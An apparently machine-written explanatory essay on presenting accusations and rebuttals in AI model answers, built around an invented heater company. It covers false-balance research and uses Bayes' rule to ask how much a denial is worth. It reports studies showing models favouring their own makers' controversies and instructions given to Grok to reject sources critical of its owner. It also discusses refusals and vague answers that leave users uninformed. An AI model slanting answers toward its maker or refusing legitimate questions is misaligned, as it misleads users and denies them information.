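# Presenting accusations alongside rebuttals as a neutrality strategy for AI models

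## What it means to give both sides of an accusation

People ask AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about allegations against companies, politicians, governments and private individuals. In many cases, the accused denies the allegation and no court or inquiry has settled the matter. A model can then report both the accusation and the reply without indicating which has better support. Journalists have long worked in a similar way. The approach looks fair and avoids drawing conclusions from thin evidence. But it can also spread a baseless charge or make a well-documented one look as likely to be false as true, so whether it is a sound default remains an open question.

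### One question, four answers

Take an invented company, Veldar, that makes electric heaters. A former engineer has sued it, saying that managers knew in 2021 that a thermostat in the best-selling model could jam and overheat, and that they hid the fault from customers. Veldar says this is false. The court file contains the company's own test report from March 2021, in which the thermostat jammed in 9 of 200 heaters. Veldar first warned customers in 2023, after several fires. No public document shows who decided to wait, or why. A user asks a chatbot whether Veldar hid a dangerous defect, and the chatbot might give any of these answers:

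| Kind of answer | Wording |
|---|---|
| Refusal | I can't comment on allegations against specific companies. |
| Accusation alone | A former engineer says Veldar knew in 2021 that its thermostats could jam and overheat, and hid this from customers. |
| Side-by-side answer | A former engineer says Veldar knew in 2021 that its thermostats could jam and overheat, and hid this from customers. Veldar denies it. The case is still in court. |
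| Weighed answer | A former engineer says Veldar knew in 2021 that its thermostats could jam and overheat, and hid this from customers. Veldar denies it. The company's own test report from March 2021 records the fault in 9 of 200 heaters, and its first warning came in 2023, so the evidence that it knew is strong. The evidence that managers deliberately concealed the fault is weaker: no public document shows who decided to wait, and the court has not ruled. |

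The refusal avoids spreading the accusation, but it gives the user no information, even though the court file is public. The answer that reports only the accusation is literally true, since the engineer did say those things, but a reader would not learn that Veldar disputes them. It protects the company only by hedging, which means using words that weaken a claim's certainty, such as "allegedly" or, here, "a former engineer says". Hedging shows that the claim might be wrong, but not how likely that is.

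An accusation is a claim that a person, organisation, group or state did something wrong, made before the reader has the evidence to confirm it or rule it out. Veldar's reply is a denial, which is a statement by the accused that the accusation is false, with or without evidence. A refutation is evidence, from any source, that shows the accusation to be false. Shipping records would refute the accusation if they proved that Veldar replaced the thermostat before selling any heaters. "Rebuttal" covers both denials and refutations. Guilty and innocent companies both issue denials, so a denial on its own should change a reader's mind very little, while a refutation can settle the matter. An answer that gives both sides may contain either one, and a hurried reader may not notice which.

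A side-by-side answer gives only the accusation and the rebuttal. A weighed answer adds a weight-of-evidence statement, a sentence on where most of the evidence or expert opinion lies and how strong that support is. This statement need not be a verdict. In the Veldar case, a weighed answer splits the charge into knowledge and concealment and reports a different degree of support for each. If the evidence is even, a weighed answer includes that fact, so the reader doesn't have to guess whether the model found the evidence evenly matched or didn't examine it.

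False balance means giving two positions similar standing when the evidence for them is very unequal. The side-by-side answer about whether Veldar knew of the fault sets a sworn claim against a press statement and leaves out the test report that would help a reader choose between them. If the shipping records exist and clear the company, the same answer would be unfair to Veldar instead.

An answer that repeats an accusation carries two further risks, even if it also rebuts the accusation. The first is what psychologists call the illusory truth effect, in which people tend to rate a statement as truer because they have seen it before. The second is the continued influence effect, in which false information keeps affecting people's judgment after they have been told it is false.

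An impartial speaker can present both sides of an accusation and still judge between them, as courts do. Green (2023), in *The BBC and impartiality*, points out that a judge must give each side a fair hearing and then decide, often spending much of the judgment on why one set of facts was preferable to the other. Impartiality governs how the judge evaluates the two sides and is no reason to skip the evaluation. Hearing both sides and declining to weigh them are therefore separate choices, though the comparison does not show that a chatbot can weigh them well. A judge can order a company to hand over documents and can watch lawyers cross-examine its witnesses, and a losing party can usually appeal, whereas a chatbot works from whatever text it has.

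### What kind of dispute it is

People speak of "both sides" in disputes that have little in common. An accusation concerns what a particular party did on a particular occasion. The evidence consists of documents, testimony and admissions, and the accused often has the best evidence. There is usually no body of experts to poll, and the known facts can change overnight when a witness recants or a court unseals a file. Balance here is largely a matter of procedure. Fairness requires that the accused get a chance to answer and that the audience hear the answer, because the accused can lose a livelihood over the charge and may know something nobody else does.

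Empirical questions on which experts largely agree, such as whether vaccines are beneficial or whether humans are changing the climate, differ from accusations because they do not depend on one party's conduct. Many independent groups have studied them, and scientific bodies publish summaries of the findings. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) states that setting two positions against each other reduces bias only if equal evidence supports both. Otherwise, the even split is itself a source of bias. Balance on such questions therefore requires giving each position weight in proportion to the evidence for it.

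Other disagreements are about values, such as how harshly the law should punish a firm that delays a safety warning. Facts are relevant to these disagreements but don't settle them, because people can agree on every fact and still rank deterrence, mercy and cost differently. Equal treatment makes sense here. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) quotes the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who said that when an issue is political or social, presenting both sides' most compelling arguments with equal weight is a fundamental check on biased reporting. He thought the same rule caused trouble in science, where it seems to demand equal weight for claims that don't merit it. Some tests of AI models apply the political version of the idea by scoring even-handedness, which is whether a model treats requests from opposing political sides with equal depth and quality.

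Real cases mix these kinds of question. Whether Veldar's managers knew about the thermostat is a question about conduct. Whether a jammed thermostat of that design can start a fire is a question for engineers, who may well agree. Whether two years was an unforgivable delay depends partly on values. A model that handles all three questions the same way will get at least one wrong, either by treating the engineering as a matter of opinion or by presenting a moral judgment as fact.

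The mixture also limits how far research on false balance applies, since most of it concerns settled science. A reporter who wants to know where climate scientists stand can consult an assessment by hundreds of them, but nobody publishes a similar assessment of whether a heater company lied. The lesson about proportion still applies to accusations when the evidence is lopsided and somebody can point to it, but it applies poorly when the public record is one person's word against another's.

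### Where the practice comes from

Journalists owe the accused a chance to reply. Under the US Society of Professional Journalists' *Code of Ethics* (2014), reporters should diligently seek out the subjects of their coverage to let them respond to allegations of wrongdoing. Similarly, the *Broadcasting Code* (2017) of Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, provides that when a programme alleges wrongdoing or incompetence, those concerned should normally get "an appropriate and timely opportunity to respond".

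Both codes combine the right of reply with duties to check. SPJ also expects journalists to verify information before releasing it, and Ofcom expects broadcasters to take reasonable care not to unfairly present, disregard or omit material facts. The reply was meant to supplement the reporter's own inquiries, so a writer who prints the charge and the denial without checking the facts has followed only the easiest part of the rule.

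The habit of giving the two sides similar space also comes from the norm of objectivity. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, trace this norm to the period when journalism became a profession and set itself apart from the partisan press. Balance was a practical way to look objective. The political scientist Robert Entman, whose definition Boykoff and Boykoff adopt, described it as presenting the views of legitimate spokespersons for the conflicting sides and giving them "roughly equal attention". Balance also saved work. Boykoff and Boykoff cite Sharon Dunwoody and Hans Peter Peters, who observed that it often serves as "a surrogate for validity checks", because a typical reporter has neither the time nor the expertise to test a technical claim.

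British rules on political impartiality restrict broadcasters' opinions but leave room to report that one side has its facts wrong. Ofcom's *Broadcast Code Section 5* bars broadcasters from airing their own opinions on political and industrial controversies and on current public policy.

### The count that made false balance famous

Boykoff and Boykoff produced the best-known figures used to criticize balanced reporting. They searched for "global warming" in four US newspapers, the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, the New York Times and the Los Angeles Times, from 1988 to 2002. Excluding opinion pieces and letters, they found 3,543 news articles and drew a sample of 636. Of these, 340 discussed whether humans were contributing to warming, and the researchers sorted those by how they handled the question.

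Of the articles, 52.65% were balanced, giving roughly equal attention to the view that humans contributed to global warming and the view that natural fluctuations explained all of it. Another 35.29% presented both sides but stressed the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff judged closest to the science. About 6% stressed doubt about the human contribution, and about 6% presented only the case for it. In 1988 and 1989, most coverage emphasised the human role. Most coverage was balanced from 1990, as the issue became more political and a small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople became regular sources. Following the norm of balance made coverage less accurate over time, while the scientific case for human influence was getting stronger.

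The same paper's larger figure, 78.20%, deserves less trust. It is the share of 367 articles on what to do about warming that gave balanced treatment to options from cautious and voluntary to urgent and mandatory. The researchers counted this as bias too, because they believed the scientific community agreed on immediate, mandatory action. Inkstain's blog post *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that the paper found a real problem in how journalists described the science, but objects that it conflates scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. The objection seems right. Scientists can establish what emissions will do, but they have no special authority on the costs and priorities involved in deciding whether a country should cut them by law or through voluntary schemes. A newspaper that presents several answers to that question may be doing its job.

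One reason to redo the 2004 count was that later writers kept citing it as if it described current newspapers. McAllister and colleagues, including Maxwell Boykoff, coded 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers and newspaper groups in the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. Of these, 2,662 dealt with the causes of climate change. The team classed 2,397 (90%) as accurate, 150 (under 6%) as falsely balanced and 113 (about 4%) as playing down or denying the human role. The share of accurate articles ranged from 82% in 2010, just after the theft of climate researchers' emails that the press called "climategate", to 96% in 2015. Some right-leaning papers did much worse than the average. At Canada's National Post, about 71% of the relevant articles were accurate, and a fifth played down or denied the human role.

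The two counts are not directly comparable. Only the New York Times and the Washington Post appear in both, and the later sample includes letters and editorials. Its "accurate" class also includes articles that assume human-caused warming while reporting something else, such as a Senate bill to cut emissions. Still, false balance accounted for only about 7% of relevant articles in the New York Times and 4% in the Washington Post, and differences in method are unlikely to explain such a large drop from a majority. The drop suggests that newsrooms can change this habit. McAllister and colleagues conclude that people should stop making blanket statements about the dominance of balanced climate coverage.

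### The BBC's slow change of policy

The BBC is one example of such a change. In 2011 the geneticist Steve Jones reviewed its science output for the BBC Trust, then the corporation's governing body. He found the coverage generally of high quality, as Chemistry World reported, but thought it gave a platform to marginal opinions with little scientific merit. Carbon Brief's *A quick audit of ‘due weight’ in the BBC’s coverage* (2012) quotes the review's description of climate reporting as a "microcosm of false balance". Jones proposed that programmes apply "due weight" by conveying where scientific opinion lies while keeping room for real scientific disagreement.

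Producers did not always follow this guidance. Carbon Brief listed several lapses from 2012, including an edition of Newsnight about melting Arctic ice. The programme had apparently booked two politicians to discuss government policy, a dispute over values that suited the debate format, but on air they ended up arguing about the science, which was a question for experts. In 2014 Jones said that BBC News was still making the same mistakes (Ponsford, 2014, *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’*). In a later report, described in CBS News' *BBC tries to improve climate for climate coverage*, the Trust urged the corporation to avoid false balance "between fact and opinion" and to train staff to represent the weight of scientific agreement.

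The BBC issued formal guidance on climate only in September 2018. Five months earlier, Ofcom had ruled that its radio programme *Today* broke broadcasting rules by not sufficiently challenging false claims from Lord Lawson, a former chancellor who chaired a climate-sceptic lobby group. Hickman (2018) published the guidance in *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change*. It told journalists that they no longer needed a "denier" to balance a climate item, just as they would not book someone to deny that Manchester United had won 2-0 last Saturday. Sceptics could still join debates about policy or the speed of future warming, and outright deniers could still appear if a knowledgeable interviewer challenged them.

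This is weight-of-evidence reporting, which includes the conflicting views and indicates where most experts stand. The psychologist Derek Koehler wrote in the University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* (2016) that the BBC had adopted this approach, although his experiments suggested that it works imperfectly on readers. The BBC's policy has continued to change. The trade magazine Broadcast reported that its 2025 guidelines place impartiality ahead of accuracy and extend it from politics and public policy to a broader class of "controversial issues".

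The football comparison also shows the limit of applying the BBC's approach to accusations. A match has a referee and a final score, but people tend to ask about an accusation before any court or regulator has ruled on it.

### From the newsroom to the chatbot

AI developers adopted the practice for their own reasons. They sell one product to people who disagree about politics, and any sign of partisanship drives away customers and attracts hostility from politicians. Their models sometimes state falsehoods fluently, and a false statement about a named person can lead to a lawsuit. Reporting what each party says looks safer than deciding who is right, and several developers now publish rules for balanced treatment of contested topics.

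A reporter who writes that Veldar denies a charge has usually called Veldar, described the specific allegation and set a deadline for a reply. A chatbot normally repeats a denial that someone else obtained instead, perhaps years ago and perhaps in response to a narrower charge. If the accused is a private person whose reply no outlet published, the model may find no rebuttal, and its answer will be one-sided even though nobody chose to make it so.

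No editor reads a chatbot's answer before it goes out, and usually only the user reads it afterwards. Everyone who reads a newspaper article sees the same text, so the accused, a rival paper or a lawyer can spot an error and demand a correction. A chatbot writes a new answer for each person, shaped by how they phrased the question. Veldar might never learn what the chatbot had told a customer, and the developer has no equivalent of a newspaper's corrections page.

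One advantage of the private exchange is that the user can reply. Someone who gets the side-by-side answer can ask what the test report contained, and a good model can then go through it. That helps users who know there is something to ask about, but a user who reads that the engineer says one thing and Veldar another, then closes the window, has only the first answer. The model's default wording works more like an editorial policy than like one reporter's judgment on one story, because the same model answers a very large number of people and a small slant in its wording recurs wherever the question comes up.

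## Arguments for and against giving both sides by default

Because a default applies to everyone who asks about an accusation, the reasons for it need to hold for most accusations. Defenders of presenting both sides argue that it is fair to the accused, respects the user's judgment, and suits a model that makes mistakes. They also argue that it stops one company's product from settling disputes for millions of people and is acceptable to people of opposing politics. These are good reasons to report the accused's reply, but weaker reasons to leave out what the evidence shows.

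### What the accused is owed

The argument from fairness starts with the harm a false accusation can do to the accused. A user who hears a false charge against Veldar loses little, but the company may lose a customer, and a manager named in the charge may lose a job. The accused takes no part in the conversation, so nobody there will object if the model leaves out the company's denial, which takes only one sentence to include.

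However, if shipping records clear Veldar, an answer that sets the engineer's accusation beside a bare denial leaves an innocent company under suspicion. The format can also be unfair to the accuser. Phillips (2018), in *The Oxygen of Amplification*, drew on interviews with 50 people who know the news media well to advise journalists on covering extremists and online harassment. She warns against stories that describe an attack and then report what both the attackers and their targets say about it, because this puts the attackers on an equal footing with the people they harmed.

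Her advice assumes that the reporter knows who attacked whom, which is often what is in dispute. A defender of the default can reply that a model shouldn't presume guilt and should report the denial even when it looks weak. That seems right, but an answer that weighs the evidence also reports the denial.

### The user's own judgment

In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI calls forming opinions a core part of human autonomy and tells the assistant not to influence or constrain the user's conclusions (quoted in Finke and Casper, *Corporate Loyalty*, 2026). In the equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. On this view, a user can decide whether to trust Veldar, and a model that announces a verdict takes over a decision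 that belongs to the user.

A charge and a denial alone give the user almost nothing to judge. Someone who knows only that the engineer made an accusation and the company denied it will probably fall back on a general opinion of big companies or disgruntled employees. The user needs the test report to judge independently. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept part of this point. OpenAI counts concealing relevant facts as a form of steering. Anthropic rules out misleading by selective emphasis, and uses the term "epistemic cowardice" for deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy.

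A better version of the default would lay out the evidence without drawing a conclusion. For Veldar, the model would give the test result, the date of the first warning and the fact that no document shows who decided to wait. This may be the best answer for some users, but many people won't know whether 9 failures in 200 heaters is a lot, or how much the missing document should count in the company's favour. Withholding an explanation the model could give doesn't leave them any freer, because they can still reject its assessment, especially if they can see the reasons for it.

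### A fallible judge with a very large audience

Language models learn from text that developers collected up to some date, and web search only partly covers what has happened since. A model may describe a case as pending hours after a court dismissed it. It may also confuse two companies with similar names, or treat one newspaper's error as established fact because forty websites copied it. Declaring someone guilty on that basis could do serious harm and exposes the developer to legal risk.

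Each side's words can go out of date too, so reporting them is less safe than it looks. If Veldar admitted the fault last week, "Veldar denies it" is now false. The best reply is that an outdated denial usually does less damage than a mistaken finding of guilt. That is a reason for a model to give the date of its evidence and to draw strong conclusions only when the record is strong, but not a reason to avoid reporting what a test report contains.

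Models can also favour the companies that made them. Finke and Casper asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 differently worded prompts, and scored how favourable the answers were. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own makers' controversies more favourably than those of other companies. The researchers found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no partiality and 1 means that a model always favours its maker and never favours anyone else. In one answer, a DeepSeek model that had been told to commit to a single response dismissed OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, calling it an unsubstantiated claim by a direct competitor.

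The study measured how favourable the answers were, so it can't show how often they were wrong. Still, it gives a good reason to distrust a model's verdict on its own maker. A rule that models must present accusations alongside rebuttals would have prevented DeepSeek's flat dismissal, but a biased model could still pick the weakest version of the accusation and the most persuasive version of the rebuttal.

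A large audience makes all of these errors worse. Anthropic cites this as a reason for caution, since Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its views could have an outsized effect on society. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) warns that if a few models distribute most knowledge, a few dominant institutions will again control what spreads. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) adds that people who rely on systems with overlapping training data and similar objectives may converge on whatever those systems produce.

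But declining to judge is also a policy, and it reaches just as many people. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel et al., 2025) argues that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. In a dispute between a company and a former employee, the stronger side is usually the company, which may be content for people to hear that the matter is disputed. If a chatbot tells a million people that it is an open question whether Veldar knew about the fault, they all get the same wrong impression. A defender of giving both sides might answer that it is easier to correct people who are in doubt than people who are convinced. Perhaps so, but doubt is also risky in this case, because owners may go on using the heaters.

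Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine a thousand different users sending the same message and look for the best response to all of them. Those asking about Veldar might include heater owners, reporters, employees and shareholders. Nearly all of them would benefit from knowing about the test report, but few need the model's opinion of the managers' motives.

### Acceptance across political divides

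Balanced answers are popular. News Literacy Matters cites a Pew survey in which three in four members of the public wanted every side of a story to get the same coverage, a view most journalists rejected. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues such as abortion and gun control. The balanced answers gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 1, their approval averaged 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. Answers that argued for the reader's own side scored about 0.75, and those that argued for the other side scored below 0.5. Balance therefore reduced approval only slightly on average, although the reduction reached 26% for conservatives on abortion.

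Both sides' trust matters because people who distrust an assistant can switch to another. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes new chatbots built by conservative social media companies and warns that AI could fracture along partisan lines. An assistant that both sides trust can tell people on each side things they would not accept from an opponent.

However, Stray and colleagues deliberately studied disputes about values, such as whether to support carbon taxes, and avoided factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. Whether an accusation is true is a factual question, and people's approval of an answer can't establish whether Veldar's managers read a test report in 2021. Supporters of an accused politician may approve of an answer because it leaves out the evidence against him. The researchers suggest that having to satisfy opposing groups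 will also encourage factual accuracy, but they haven't tested this on factual disputes. Even on questions of value, some of their participants complained of false both-sides-ism.

The best reply is that an accurate answer informs only people who believe it. This is a serious point when the accusations are against politicians, and a reason to use calm wording and sources that both parties respect. It has much less force when the accusations are against a heater company, since hardly anyone judges such a company by party loyalty.

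### How much a denial is worth

Some rebuttals provide little evidence of innocence. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a rebuttal's weight depends on how much more often it would appear if the accused were innocent than if they were guilty. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose that half of 2,000 accusations are true, and that 90% of the guilty and 98% of the innocent deny the charge. Then 900 guilty parties and 980 innocent ones issue denials, so about 48% of those who deny are guilty. A denial therefore lowers the probability of guilt only from 50% to about 48%.

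Now suppose a document turns up that exists for 50% of innocent people who deny an accusation and 5% of guilty people who deny one, which makes it ten times more likely to exist if the accused is innocent.

| What the reader knows | Guilty | Innocent | Chance of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the accusation | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| The accused denies it | 900 | 980 | 48% |
| The document exists as well | 45 | 490 | 8% |

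The same calculation can be done with odds, which are the chance of guilt divided by the chance of innocence. The odds start at 1. The denial multiplies them by 0.90/0.98 and the document multiplies them by 1/10, which gives about 0.092. Dividing 0.092 by 1.092 gives a probability of guilt of about 8%.

A denial and a refutation therefore deserve different treatment. "Veldar disputes this" would fit both the second row and the third, although the chance of guilt is six times higher in one than in the other. A side-by-side answer could also use identical words whether the chance of guilt before the denial is 95% or 5%. The denial lowers either figure by less than half a percentage point.

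Denials can be useful evidence where guilty parties have reasons not to make them. Some regulators treat firms leniently if they admit wrongdoing, and some guilty people would rather say nothing than tell a lie that could be exposed later. If 30% of 1,000 guilty parties and 98% of 1,000 innocent parties deny an accusation, 300 of the 1,280 denials come from guilty parties, so a denial lowers the chance of guilt from 50% to about 23%. But if lawyers tell all their clients to keep quiet, denials become rarer in both groups, and a denial may again be weak evidence. A model should therefore consider what a guilty party in that position would be likely to do.

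A denial is also stronger evidence if it can be checked. A guilty company risks nothing by saying "These claims are baseless," but it takes a risk by saying "We replaced the thermostat in January 2021," because the engineer's lawyers can ask for the invoices. The document in the example also justifies a factor of ten only if Veldar couldn't easily have created it after the event. A memo that Veldar wrote after the lawsuit began would count for much less than a supplier's dated records.

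The example also gives a good reason to mention even a routine denial. With the original figures, 100 guilty parties and 20 innocent ones do not deny the charge, so 83% of those who do not deny it are guilty. A reader who hears no denial may assume there was none and conclude that the accused is probably guilty. Reporting the denial prevents that mistake. If the model finds no reply, it should say so, since the accused may never have been asked for one.

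### How a true report can mislead

*The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* (Terzian, 2025, *Episteme*) explains how a report can mislead people even if every sentence in it is true. Terzian builds on work by the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey on a pattern of reasoning they call bothsiderism. In her version, a news outlet presents a question as disputed, and the audience accepts that the dispute exists. The audience then concludes that the evidence hasn't settled the question and that it is wiser to suspend judgment.

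Staying undecided is often sensible when two sources disagree. Terzian imagines someone who finds an unsigned painting and asks two art experts whether it is by a famous artist. One says it is and the other says it isn't. The owner has no reason to trust either expert more, so is right to stay undecided. Terzian then imagines a newspaper that reports a similar disagreement without mentioning that one expert used a method most art historians consider unreliable. The reader also stays undecided, and ends up with a false picture of the evidence.

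Terzian's main case is a 2018 BBC local radio debate on whether climate change is real. By inviting a denier to debate, the BBC gave listeners reason to think that he was credible and that the evidence was divided. Philosophers call these clues higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about the quality of other evidence. Most listeners can't check the science themselves, so suspending judgment may be the rational response to what they heard, even though it leads them to the wrong conclusion.

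Terzian also explains why the broadcaster deserves most of the blame. Listeners assume that a speaker includes things for a reason, and they infer the speaker's meaning from those choices. Two contradictory claims can't both be true, so a listener who hears both will look for the point of quoting them. One listener may conclude that each side has something worthwhile to contribute, and another that experts remain divided. The broadcaster may have intended neither message, but it could easily have foreseen both, so Terzian judges it reckless or negligent rather than deliberately deceptive.

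One of Terzian's examples is closer to an accusation. During the 2019 British election campaign, the Conservative Party claimed to be building 40 new hospitals, which public documents contradicted. She cites Hughes and colleagues' study of the coverage. BBC television news presented the claim by Boris Johnson, the Conservative leader, alongside a rebuttal from the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn. The BBC's own fact-checkers had concluded that the claim was wrong, but the BBC published that finding only online.

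Part of this argument applies to chatbots. When a user asks about the engineer's charge, the model's mention of the engineer is only weak evidence that the engineer is credible, because the user chose the subject. But presenting both sides still suggests that the evidence is divided. Someone who asks whether Veldar knew about the fault and gets two opposed statements will reasonably assume that the model would have mentioned a test report if one existed. A model can prevent this by stating which sources it checked, for example that it has read news reports but not the court file.

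If the record is only one person's word against another's, suspending judgment is correct and Terzian's objection doesn't apply. Her argument also includes no method for telling which cases are like this. Gerken (2019), in *How to balance Balanced Reporting and Reliable Reporting*, describes a tension between presenting diverse viewpoints and presenting the most reliable testimony. The most reliable testimony about an accusation may come from someone other than the accuser or the accused. A fire inspector's report could be better evidence than anything the engineer or Veldar has said, and an answer with only two sides has no obvious place for it.

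### What repetition rewards

Even a good rebuttal publicizes the accusation it answers. Phillips found that journalists who covered the American far right around the 2016 election worried that critical coverage made its messages more visible and more credible. She recommends that reporters ask whether a story has passed a tipping point by spreading beyond the community where it began. She advises leaving it alone for the time being if it hasn't and if debunking it would teach readers nothing and give them nothing to act on.

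A user who types an accusation into a chatbot already knows of it, so a reply adds little exposure, although repetition alone can make a claim seem truer. The danger is greater when the model brings up the accusation itself. Suppose somebody asks for a short biography of Veldar's chief designer, and the model adds an anonymous forum post accusing her of theft, followed by her denial. The user now associates her with theft because of an accusation they would otherwise never have heard. Phillips's test fits this case well, and a model should need much better evidence to volunteer an accusation than to answer a question about one.

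Guaranteeing every accusation a hearing also affects what accusations people make in future. In another invented example, a town produces 100 true accusations and 100 false ones a year. If giving each one a respectful mention attracts another 200 false accusations, the share that is true falls from a half to a quarter. Innocent people then face more accusations, and people with true accusations become harder to believe. Phillips similarly argues that heavy coverage of harassment campaigns shows attackers that their methods work.

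AI systems may also make a planted story look confirmed. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* describes AI systems reporting news that other AI systems then take in and spread. A model that counts those copies as separate sources can mistake one invented accusation for several independent reports.

False accusers and guilty parties who deny everything can both abuse a rule that gives both sides regardless of the strength of the evidence. If a flat denial is enough to make a charge "disputed", a company has every reason to issue one, even when a damaging test report is in the court file. Terzian notes that corporations have exploited false balance to confuse the public about settled science.

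### The cost of silence

Models could require some evidence before repeating an accusation, but a strict requirement can also harm people. The journalists Phillips interviewed tended to list the dangers of publicity and then immediately the dangers of doing nothing, such as a worse account filling the gap or a reporter who understands the subject less getting there first. Similarly, a user whose chatbot won't discuss Veldar could turn to an angry video about it instead. Fisher and colleagues add that refusing to answer can keep people from information they need, and that a model that refuses only on one political side becomes biased overall. Anthropic likewise tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

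Staying silent about unproven accusations also tends to protect the powerful. The first person to accuse a large institution often has only their own testimony, while the institution holds the records and can afford years of litigation. If a model waited for a court ruling, it could not tell users about the accusations against Veldar during the years when they might still be using the heaters.

Developers may also want to protect people they favour. Finke and Casper cite a statement by Igor Babuschkin, then head of engineering at xAI, about the standing instructions for the company's chatbot, Grok. The instructions had been changed to make Grok reject sources that mention Elon Musk, who runs xAI, or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. If such a company sets an evidence requirement, it needs to be public and to apply to the company's owner as strictly as to anyone else.

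When a user asks directly about an unsupported rumour, the model can say it found no evidence for it. This avoids giving the rumour equal standing and doesn't leave the user to search elsewhere. The model should not call the rumour false unless somebody has refuted it, because a true accusation may also lack public evidence at first.

### Separating facts from values

Another proposal is to separate factual claims from value judgments instead of organising answers around two parties. The model weighs the facts and, where people want different things, makes its conclusion conditional on what the user cares about. It might explain that Veldar was about two years late if a firm should warn customers at the first sign of a fire risk. If a firm may first confirm that a laboratory fault also occurs in people's homes, whether Veldar was late depends on when it received its first reports of fires.

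This fits accusations better than a two-sided format does, because the model can be firm about the test report and modest about blame. But it doesn't help when the facts are uncertain, as they often are when an accusation is new. Many of the words used in accusations also mix fact with judgment. Someone who says Veldar's managers "hid" something is making a claim about their intent, which no public document settles. The word also implies that they owed their customers an earlier warning, and whether they did depends on how sure a firm should be before it frightens people.

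## Experiments on two-sided reports of questions experts have settled

Terzian's argument implies that people who hear one expert on each side of a question should think experts are divided, even when nearly all of them agree. Researchers have tested this mainly on climate change and vaccines, where they can compare people's impressions with a known level of agreement. Most of the experiments support the prediction. They also suggest that telling people where most experts stand corrects much of this false impression, although researchers differ on how much.

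### Balanced articles on their own

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read claims for and against the discredited link between vaccines and autism, claims from only one side, or something unrelated. Those who read both sides were less certain that vaccines did not cause autism and more likely to think experts were divided. The review *Paracetamol in pregnancy* argues that journalists repeated the mistake in September 2025, when they treated the US president's warnings about the painkiller and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

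In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) report a survey experiment that asked 714 Americans what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The true figure is about 97%. People who had read nothing beforehand guessed 68.9% on average. Those who first read a mock news article in which mainstream scientists presented their research and contrarian scientists rejected it guessed 63.5%. This 5.4-point drop was barely statistically significant, and the article had no significant effect on whether people accepted human-caused warming. The drop was also much smaller than the 28 points by which people who had read nothing already underestimated the agreement.

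In *When Fairness Is Flawed*, Imundo and Rapp (2021) used three experiments on climate change to test the contrarian view separately from the balanced format. Contrarian claims alone made people think experts agreed less. Pairing the claims with the consensus view did not prevent this, and the contrarian's expertise made no difference. In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, Rapp suggests that some people start to doubt the consensus or lose track of what is true, while others prefer the more comforting answer.

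Some earlier results were less clear. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) describes a 2004 experiment by Corbett and Durfee in which a dissenting expert's comments had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed. In a 2012 experiment by Jensen and Hurley, conflicting articles raised uncertainty on one issue and lowered it on another.

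### Conflicting comments beside an exact count

Readers of a balanced article can reasonably think that experts are divided, because the article may be their only evidence. But everyone in Koehler's experiments saw a complete count of the opinions on a real panel of experts, and some people also saw a comment from one expert on each side. Koehler told them how he had chosen the comments, so the comments added no information about how the panel was split. Any effect they had on people's estimates of the split was therefore an error.

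His first three experiments used reviews of ten films, five that critics broadly liked and five that divided them. American online workers saw how many reviews of each film were positive, mixed or negative, but not its title, and estimated its overall score from 0 to 100. Some also read excerpts from the most positive and the most negative review, while others read two middling excerpts instead. After exclusions, the three experiments had 184, 275 and 281 participants.

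People relied mostly on the count. In the first experiment, those who saw only the count rated the well-liked films 35.4 points above the others on average, and the clashing excerpts narrowed this gap to 34.3 points. The excerpts narrowed it by 0.4 points in the second experiment and by 4.6 in the third, in which Koehler had people rate each excerpt, which made them pay attention to it. On his main measure, which corrected for how widely each person spread their ratings, the distortion was small to moderate, at 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations respectively.

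People's general impression of the critics changed much more. At the end of the third experiment, they rated how far the critics had agreed. The average was 3.63 among people who saw only the count and 2.53 among those who also read conflicting excerpts, a difference of about one standard deviation. Some of the second group may have been rating only the excerpts, since the questions referred to "the reviews". But it is also possible to estimate a score fairly well from a table and still feel that critics rarely agree.

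Koehler's fourth experiment was closer to news reporting. He showed each of 393 people one of four statements about economics, with the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, were uncertain or disagreed. Participants rated the economists' agreement on a seven-point scale, estimated the chance that two randomly chosen panel members would share an opinion, and predicted how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement. The percentages are enough to calculate the correct chance for two panel members, which the last column gives.

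| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two experts share an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | about 87% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | about 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | about 34% |
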